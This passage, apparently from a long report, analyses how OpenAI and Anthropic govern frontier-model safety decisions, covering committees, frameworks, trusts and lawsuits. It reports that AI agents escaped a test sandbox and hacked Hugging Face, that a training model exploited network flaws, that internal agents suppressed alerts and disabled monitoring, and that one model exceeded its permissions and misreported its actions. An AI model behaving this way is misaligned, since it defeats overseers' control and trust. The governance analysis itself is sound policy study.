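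Under Appendix B, the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports and information, but only the full board can overrule the chief executive by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. This matters because the chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on the board but left the committee in 2024.

### What the attorneys general obtained

When OpenAI wrote Appendix B, a nonprofit controlled its business. In October 2025 the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

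OpenAI could not easily have done this over the objections of two state attorneys general, Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based. According to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025), the two attorneys general could complicate or potentially halt the plan. In September 2025, after several deaths that families linked to ChatGPT, they wrote to OpenAI that neither it nor the industry was where it needed to be on safety. Bonta said he was interested in the outcome and would leave the method to the company.

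The two offices let the restructuring go ahead on terms that Delaware set out in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee stayed in the Foundation, with authority over the safety and security of model development and release throughout the company. It can require additional safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and may observe the company's board meetings, but is not a director of the company. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' returns.

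These are substantial, and Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee has no comparable powers. The mission rule also addresses the conflict between risk to the firm and risk to the public. A board that ignored returns would buy the $1 billion safeguard that the hypothetical developer's shareholders had no reason to want. But the rule applies to directors, and Appendix B leaves release decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, who need not be a director.

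Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against the restructuring, considers the restructuring a major loss for the public but acknowledges that the nonprofit kept this responsibility for safety. It writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective approval right over the company's actions, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

The committee can halt a release, but its approval is not required, so a release goes ahead unless the committee acts. It can only act if it knows about the release beforehand. Appendix B gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for more, but does not require leadership to tell it about a planned release or a rejected recommendation. OpenAI may do so in practice. Because OpenAI has not updated its account of how decisions are made since the restructuring, the appendix still omits the committee's power to halt.

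The committee is also less separate from the company than its place in the Foundation suggests. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion at the time, so a delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation $1.3 billion on paper. The directors do not receive that money themselves, but they plan to spend it on charity. In 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee has a more independent reporting line than the advisory group, but outsiders cannot tell how it uses its position.

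### A separate chain for legal duties

OpenAI's subsidiaries and lawyers share responsibility for its legal duties. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, the American operating company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of the models in the European Union, is responsible for complying with the EU Code, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

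The two frameworks also have different procedures for making changes. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The group can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, as can executives such as the chief information security officer and the general counsel. OpenAI's legal function oversees that process and determines which updates the document needs. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but neither has to approve an update before it takes effect. OpenAI publishes material updates, with its reasons, within 30 days.

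It makes sense for lawyers to be responsible for a document whose purpose is legal compliance. But they have a reason to leave out strict commitments, even ones that would reduce risk, because a regulator could enforce them.

The Irish directors might have some influence over releases, because their company answers to the EU's AI Office for the models and could presumably refuse to offer one in Europe. But the framework does not expressly let them block a release, and it describes no way for them to learn of a dispute among the people who train and test the models. Parent companies also normally appoint their subsidiaries' directors. The board with the European legal duty therefore probably depends on the executives whose decisions it oversees.

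### Decisions on the public record in 2026

OpenAI stopped or slowed its own work several times between July and September 2026. The public record is clearer about who explained these decisions than about who made them.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who explained it by name | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Nobody | The Hugging Face incident |
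| 7 August | Treated the model Astra as possibly Critical and paused work on it that fell short of new security rules | Nobody | Preparedness Framework |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week training pause, a hold on its largest planned run and a rewrite of the framework | Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | Higher standards for monitoring, alignment and security |
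| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical for cyber attack and that its safeguards were sufficient for release | Glaese | Preparedness Framework |
| After 20 September | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | Nobody | Need for further precautions |
| 28 September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | The company's bar for safety and alignment |

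OpenAI's three posts from August and 1 September mention neither the advisory group nor the committee, though both may have been closely involved. Under Appendix B, the group should have assessed Astra's abilities, and the chief executive or a delegate should have accepted the residual risk. Outsiders cannot confirm from these posts that OpenAI followed this procedure.

### The Hugging Face incident

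In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the test involved two models, one of them unreleased. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour.

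There is no public record of who approved the test's conditions. Appendix B would not have established who had to approve them, because it deals mainly with deployments. The framework covers some agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and it allows the company to assess a model during development if the company expects a severe risk. But it does not require the advisory group to approve an evaluation before staff run it.

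This is awkward because the framework makes such evaluations necessary. To find out what a determined attacker could do, OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and gives it the best available tools, which makes it more dangerous than the version customers get. The framework does require safeguards against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI deploys a model with High cyber abilities internally on a large scale. The advisory group settles doubts about coverage, so it would decide whether hundreds of agents in an evaluation count as a large-scale deployment, but there is no public evidence that anyone asked it to.

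OpenAI said on 1 September that, according to its later tests, the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the incident. This is reassuring for customers but reflects less well on the company's governance, because OpenAI had adequate protections and did not apply them to its own research. OpenAI had said in August that its monitoring focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not cover every run in which models used tools.

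*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. OpenAI also called it evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls. Not For Private Gain calls the incident the most significant test so far of the governance arrangements created by the restructuring. It traces the problem to two months before the disclosure, when models in training discovered how to exploit their surroundings. If that is right, there was time for a warning to reach the committee, but whether one did is not public.

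### Who writes the reports now?

The advisory group depends on the staff who test models and write the reports. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber attack risks.

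OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to Saachi Jain. Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, so the dispute is more about whether the team still exists than about how the work is arranged. Constantin concludes that no single team now has a full view of the risks.

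That could be a real loss. If one group of specialists assesses Astra's hacking ability and another its ability to do AI research, each may find its own results tolerable, even though a model that can do both could be much harder to contain. But the specialists share a manager and the advisory group sees the reports, so someone can still combine the findings. The change probably makes it more important what the advisory group does and who appoints its members.

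### Astra reaches Critical before the framework is ready

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

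According to the post of 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Glaese said that researchers would have to wait until their work met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI estimated that the required monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

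The same post gave some staff an unusually clear responsibility to stop work. When the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Appendix B gives nobody below the chief executive such a role. The new rule also rightly makes a pause the default when staff are unsure.

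OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates from 2023.

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but no update appeared in time. When it announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, the words "Preparedness Framework" in its post still linked to the announcement of version 2. Soon after OpenAI published that version, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI had more than 16 months to do so. The framework also calls for a review at least once a year, though a review need not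 lead to a new version.

The missing update matters because version 2 commits OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified a Critical standard for its protections. The company kept working on Astra in August, with smaller-scale training under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that the model was Critical.

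OpenAI can fairly argue that it kept its word. Until the end of August, it knew only that Astra might be Critical. In the meantime, it set new rules for isolating and monitoring the model, and let work continue only if it met them. On this view, those rules were the Critical standard, and OpenAI applied them task by task.

The case that OpenAI kept its commitment is weaker than it looks. OpenAI has treated earlier models as crossing a threshold when in doubt, and by that practice Astra counted as Critical from 7 August. The company was still defining and introducing the new requirements when it described them on 18 August. It did not present them as the standard that version 2 calls for, and none of its three posts names anyone who approved them as that standard. OpenAI may have kept to the letter of the commitment, but it lost the main benefit of making one in advance, which is to agree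 on the rules before a valuable model depends on them.

The safeguards did improve. In tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters were in place for requests that the model didn't refuse. OpenAI also created a test in which a model facing a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the runs that simulated the original test, and Astra never did.

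OpenAI initially limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company concerned only with speed would have avoided these restrictions and interruptions. But whether 8.5% is low enough for a Critical model depends on a standard that OpenAI had not published, and on the judgement of whoever accepted the residual risk.

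### Two stops in September

The new monitoring rules were soon tested on 20 September, when a research model in training that was supposed to have no internet access found a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later.

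If this alarm had the highest priority, the staff should have paused the run after 30 minutes unless they could show that the alarm was false. They took several times as long, perhaps because the system rated the alarm lower or because they had trouble shutting the run down. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI has since solved the mechanical part of the problem with a system that can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, though somebody still has to give the order.

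OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This was a much bigger decision than ending one run and presumably came from senior management. The company disclosed the incident on 25 September, but the press accounts do not identify who ordered the halt. Appendix B does not assign such a decision to anyone in particular, although the chief executive's authority over "all final decisions" would cover it.

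Three days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model that it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do and did not always report its actions accurately. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The model had become more persistent on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds.

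The day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI gave up a planned product launch because of the model's behaviour, although no new capability threshold required it to. This is the best evidence that people responsible for safety can influence releases at the company. Jain may have made the decision with delegated authority, or may have been explaining a decision by Altman.

Who made the decision matters less here than it did with Astra, because holding a model back exposes nobody to its risks. For the same reason, a good procedure should make it easy to refuse a release and hard to approve one. The episode cannot show how OpenAI would have behaved if Jain had objected and Altman had wanted to go ahead.

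### California goes to court

On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

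According to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. The complaint also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were cyber attacks. Bonta blames a company culture that, in his view, puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reports.

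OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

Both sides rely on much the same facts. OpenAI found many of the problems itself, disclosed them and accepted expensive delays, as a company with a working safety process would. But most of the restrictions came after agents had escaped. According to CBS News, Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escapes. If he can prove this, it would damage OpenAI's defence more than the number of incidents does, because it would mean that the information existed but the people with the power to stop the tests either did not receive it or did not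 act on it.

The claim about misleading statements could also give voluntary safety policies more legal force. SB 53 lets the state sue over false statements about catastrophic risk, and the older Unfair Competition Law covers a much broader range of business statements. If the court accepts Bonta's argument, a developer could be held liable for misleading public assurances about how it trains and tests models, even where no AI law requires those assurances. A cautious company might respond by controlling its tests better or by publishing fewer assurances.

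The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Most important for the company's governance, Bonta now wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates. In 2025 he left it to the company to work out how to become safer.

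The defendants include the Foundation, even though its committee was supposed to be the check on the company. As IBTimes UK describes the claims, neither depends on whether the committee failed to use its powers, so the case may never establish how effective those powers are. Evidence from the lawsuit could still show what the committee knew before July and whether it asked for anything to be stopped.

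Two days after Bonta sued, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a procedure that starts much earlier than the one in Appendix B. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release. This covers some of what the older procedure left out. But the post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, whereas under Appendix B the group reviews every deployment within the framework's scope.

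The softer wording may reflect the larger number of decisions, many too small to need a committee. But if the wording also applies to releases, OpenAI has made its advisory group optional, and the directors would lose a regular source of written advice that might differ from the chief executive's view.

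## Anthropic: a responsible officer, a trust and the founders' votes

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision together. Under version 3.4 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, they approve its risk assessment and its plans for developing and releasing models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who elect most of the directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. The arrangement had its hardest test so far in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress and then delayed its next large training run.

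### From draft to approval

The central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all publicly available models and any internal model that Anthropic believes could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. In it, staff describe the threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify that risk.

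Specialists inside the company write the draft, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may do next. After approving the report, they promptly send it, their decision and the internal comments to the board and the Trust.

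The comments are useful. If a biologist at the company thinks the pathogen tests were too easy, the directors can read the objection in full instead of relying on an executive's summary. This partly addresses Schuett's worry that boards learn about risk only from the executives they oversee. But the directors receive the objection after the executives have decided.

The one exception is when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the report. Anthropic does not specify who determines whether the role is "major". The officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so one of the two people whose decision might need approval probably also decides whether it does. If a report spent ten pages on Anthropic's own filters and two on the fact that rivals' models can do the same things, the officer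 could treat the two pages as background, and the report would not need the Trust's approval. A trustee could object, but only after receiving the approved report.

Anthropic also makes important decisions between reports. When it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis of the risks. For an internal model, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly higher risks, which may be weeks after researchers start using it. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must then consider whether the decision to use the model still seems reasonable. This is a good way to learn from mistakes, although the people who made the decision also approve the report.

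### One officer with six duties

The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, and checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy. The officer also handles reports of violations, interprets the policy when it is unclear, and oversees how the company carries it out, including whether the company has enough resources to do so.

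A bank would divide these jobs among several people. Anthropic's officer approves plans and then receives complaints about them. Some banks avoid this conflict by letting the chief risk officer veto loans but not approve them. But on a plain reading, Anthropic's policy requires approval from both the officer and the chief executive, so the officer could stop a plan that Amodei supports, a power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks.

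In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had taken over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder. If Kaplan still holds the role, the second approval comes from someone who has a large shareholding and helps lead the research being assessed. The EU Code suggests giving risk assessment to an executive who does not also run research. A co-founder may find it easier than a hired risk officer to disagree with the chief executive, since the co-founders have worked together for years and hold similar stakes. But that independence depends on who holds the role, because the policy gives the officer no fixed term, separate reporting line or protection against dismissal.

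### What staff can see and report

Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026 they were all entitled to the unredacted report, but Anthropic decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of its S-1, the document it filed with American regulators before selling shares to the public. The 200-employee minimum is therefore just under 4% of staff.

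Even so, it would be hard to mislead all 200 readers of the full report, and Anthropic expects them to raise concerns if the public version leaves out something important. The policy does not state who chooses these readers. A group that included sceptical researchers from several teams would be a better check than one made up mostly of managers.

Employees can report possible violations anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between at least two recipients, the officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly and document what it finds. The board gets a quarterly update, which includes unfounded reports, and hears promptly about any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a procedure that lets employees ask informally whether something might break the policy.

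If a complaint concerns the officer, one of the possible recipients must be a director. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, to whom the executive recipients presumably report. It also doesn't give employees a direct route to the Trust.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post about Anthropic's ethics, summarises a critic's allegation that the company once put concealed clauses of this kind into severance agreements and backed down only after the public criticised OpenAI for something similar. If this is true, the promise corrects a real problem, and outside pressure did much to bring it about.

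Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether the company has followed the main procedures in its policy. This review comes close to the governance audit that Gomez and colleagues found missing at AI developers, and Anthropic has adopted it before Illinois requires audits. The reviewer does not judge whether Anthropic's decisions were right. Anthropic does not promise to publish the result, and its conflict-of-interest rules apply to outside reviewers of Risk Reports but do not expressly cover this reviewer.

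Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy shows the limits of such a check. Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step. A procedural reviewer would notice the missed deadline, which did no harm. But the reviewer might not notice the missing techniques unless a written procedure required them, even though leaving them out could have made a model look less capable than it was.

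### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. This gives directors more control than at OpenAI, where the chief executive or a delegate decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework. But the Trust cannot block an amendment that the board supports. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

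Anthropic gave the Trust more influence over Risk Reports in April 2026. Trustees can now request an outside review of a report, and the company's choice of reviewers needs their approval. They are also entitled to regular briefings on training, capability tests and safeguards. These powers help them stay informed, but they would usually have to go through the board to stop something.

### The Trust and its directors

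Anthropic did not think that being a public benefit corporation was enough, because the legal form allows directors to consider the public without making them answerable to it. It therefore gave a group of trustees with no ordinary shares the power to choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that the trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority.

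Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Existing trustees have since selected new ones "in consultation with" the company, as Anthropic put it when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. So the trustees have the final choice, but management can comment on the people who are supposed to oversee it.

Former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke became a trustee in July 2026. NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* lists the others as Cuéllar, Richard Fontaine and Neil "Buddy" Shah, and reports that Anthropic planned to add another. Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust and receives a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A fixed fee is safer than shares because it does not rise when the company releases a profitable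 model.

Under a policy adopted in September 2026, outside directors will get $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, annual stock awards worth $325,000. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported in October, Amodei's stake of about 2% would be worth around $30 billion. If a delay reduced the company's value by 1%, he would lose about $300 million on paper, though he has pledged most of his stake to charity. An outside director would lose $3,250 on one year's award, and a trustee would lose nothing. A director's award is too small to explain much about their decisions. Its main drawback is that the awards accumulate, so long-serving directors have more at stake.

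The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can elect and remove its own directors, who will fill most of the board's seats. If the trustees wanted Anthropic to stop a training run and Amodei refused, they would have to persuade their directors to overrule him, or replace those directors with people who would. That could take too long. The threat of replacing directors may be more effective than actually doing it, because a chief executive who expects to lose the board has a reason to give way early.

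The trustees' expertise is a further weakness. Anthropic wants the Trust to include people who know AI safety, but the four trustees in July 2026 were better known for economics, law, national security and global health. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trustees can ask for outside reviews instead of running evaluations themselves, but they need to recognise when a reassuring report should be reviewed.

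### Fifty point one per cent

The Trust shares control with seven of Anthropic's founders. Under the S-1 prospectus, a new entity called Founder LLC will hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Issuing more ordinary shares will not reduce that percentage.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
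| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors outside the Trust's seats | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes directors who make up most of the board, and generally has no other vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Generally none | Yes |

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it. The founders' financial stakes are much smaller than their voting power. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites a report that Amodei owns about 2% of the company. The shareholdings listed in Financial Express'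 *Anthropic IPO* are nearly equal, at 241 million to 245 million shares each, so the seven probably own about 14% together. Four people with roughly 8% of the company could therefore outvote everyone else on general matters.

Concentrating votes among the seven founders protects the mission from outside investors who might want Anthropic to spend less on safety. Amodei also needs the support of three other founders, whereas a founder who controls the votes alone cannot be overruled. But all seven work at the company or hold large stakes in it, and they have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, so they provide little independence from Anthropic's management.

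### How to overrule the Trust

When it set up the Trust, Anthropic allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trustees gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic regarded this stockholder power as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. A Harvard Law paper that predates the public S-1, described in Fortune (2026), identifies the investors' power to terminate the Trust as a key difference from OpenAI. The paper still presents Anthropic's structure as the better model, though not on the grounds that it removes the tension between profit and mission.

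The new share classes make insiders much more important in any attempt to override the Trust. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule it if they act together with employees. Class E, which exists partly for such special votes, gives employees votes based almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most say will therefore keep less of the money, which should reduce the influence of greed, although they may still want their donations to be as large as possible.

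OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests why this matters. After its board dismissed Sam Altman, pressure from Microsoft and from employees who held valuable shares helped bring him back within five days. TIME reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same could not happen at Anthropic. The trustees are better placed than OpenAI's old directors, because they do not run the company and investors cannot easily remove them. But if the Trust clashed with a popular chief executive, employees would now have formal votes and could also threaten to leave.

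Requiring support from both groups is still better than letting the founders act alone. If Amodei wanted a release that alarmed much of the staff, he might win over three founders but not enough employees. The Trust would be weakest when founders and staff agreed that a release was safe and only the trustees disagreed. That is also when trustees without shares are most useful, because everyone else has something to gain.

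The founders' special share will expire once enough founders have left, and the employees' class will expire with it. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. The Trust would have far more control from then on. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic anticipates the most dramatic advances in AI. If he is right, the founders will still have more power than the Trust when Anthropic faces the decisions that led it to create the Trust.

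### What changes with public shareholders

Anthropic filed confidentially to go public on 1 June 2026 and published its S-1 on 26 October. In it, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote or the election of a director, and that serving its mission could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities. Investors who buy the stock after these warnings will find it hard to complain later that Anthropic put safety first.

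Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still sell their shares. A falling share price would make raising money more expensive and reduce the value of employees' pay. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that puts Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which the company cannot cancel. Anthropic will have to keep revenue growing to meet these payments, whether or not its next model is ready.

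Anthropic's listing should make lawsuits over its mission easier. Delaware law allows shareholders to sue over how a public benefit corporation balances its duties only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% is $30 billion. After the listing, a shareholder with $2 million of stock, such as a pension fund, could sue on the grounds that the directors had neglected either the public or profits.

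Going public also makes Anthropic legally liable for what it tells investors. People who bought shares can sue if the registration statement, called the S-1, contains a material falsehood. That gives the company a strong reason to be accurate about the risks it mentions there, though lawyers may respond by making the statements vague.

Anthropic will lack some ordinary protections because the Trust controls most board seats. That makes the company a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee. The board has also created a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell,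 a former White House official. Alphabet's comparable committee does not have "safety" in its name. But the Responsible Scaling Policy gives Anthropic's committee no specific role in approving Risk Reports, and Narasimhan combines his role on it with running Novartis and chairing Anthropic's compensation committee.

Mowshowitz finds the S-1 less candid about safety than Anthropic's other writing. In his reading, the company tries to look like a normal business by playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He says its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The same capability crosses the company's most worrying threshold.

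### The promise to pause

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's plans, reports that supporters compared the pause commitment in the company's first policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. A longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

Version 3.0 removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. The old policy had required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that society cares about the total risk from all developers, and that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It says the careful company would also lose its ability to study the most advanced models and to influence how governments regulate them.

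This argument depends on how much safer Anthropic makes its rivals' models, as an invented example shows. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and its rivals' models carry 9 in 1,000. If Anthropic stopped, the total would fall from about 10 in 1,000 to 9. If it continued, its research and conduct might make the rivals' models safer, but total risk would be lower than if it stopped only if that influence cut the rivals' risk by more than a ninth.

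Anthropic can point to some influence of this kind, since it published the first safety framework and other companies later wrote their own. But its progress may also make rivals hurry, in which case continuing would be worse than the example suggests. The policy gives no estimate of either effect, so a reader could accept that the collective-action problem is real and still doubt that Anthropic's staying at the frontier reduces the problem more than it adds to it.

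The simplest objection is that Anthropic dropped a promise when keeping it began to look expensive. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* puts the company's value at about $4 billion in 2023, and its expected valuation is now about 375 times that. The timing is also awkward, because the rewrite came only two weeks after Anthropic reported that the old threshold for automated research was becoming harder to rule out. Anthropic also acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops while others race ahead, had not yet arisen.

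Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company never gave up its right to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might lower its requirements if another developer went ahead without similar protections, so on this view anyone who thought the commitment was unbreakable had misunderstood it. A policy with fewer automatic consequences might also produce more honest assessments, because it would weaken the incentive Williams and Freund describe to deny that a threshold has been crossed.

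The reply has some merit, but Anthropic could have kept the pause as its default and written a narrower exception for careless rivals. Instead it reversed the default. Under the old policy, it would stop when its safeguards were inadequate unless it decided to change the rules, whereas now it continues unless it chooses to stop or one of its limited commitments about competitors applies. A promise to hold back only when competitors do the same is much weaker, and the difference matters most when nobody knows how careful those competitors are, which is most of the time.

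In return, the public gets more disclosure. Anthropic must now explain regularly why the benefits of its models justify the risks, and admit when it considers the total risk high. The earlier policy required much less explanation for a model below the threshold. Whether this is a good exchange depends on whether anyone can act on what Anthropic discloses.

### November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

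The policy leaves this determination to the company without saying who should make it. The officer interprets the threshold, and the chief executive and the officer together approve the company's risk assessments, so they were the natural people to decide. Anthropic announced the result in its own name. There seems to be no public account of what the officer concluded, or whether the directors and trustees discussed the matter first.

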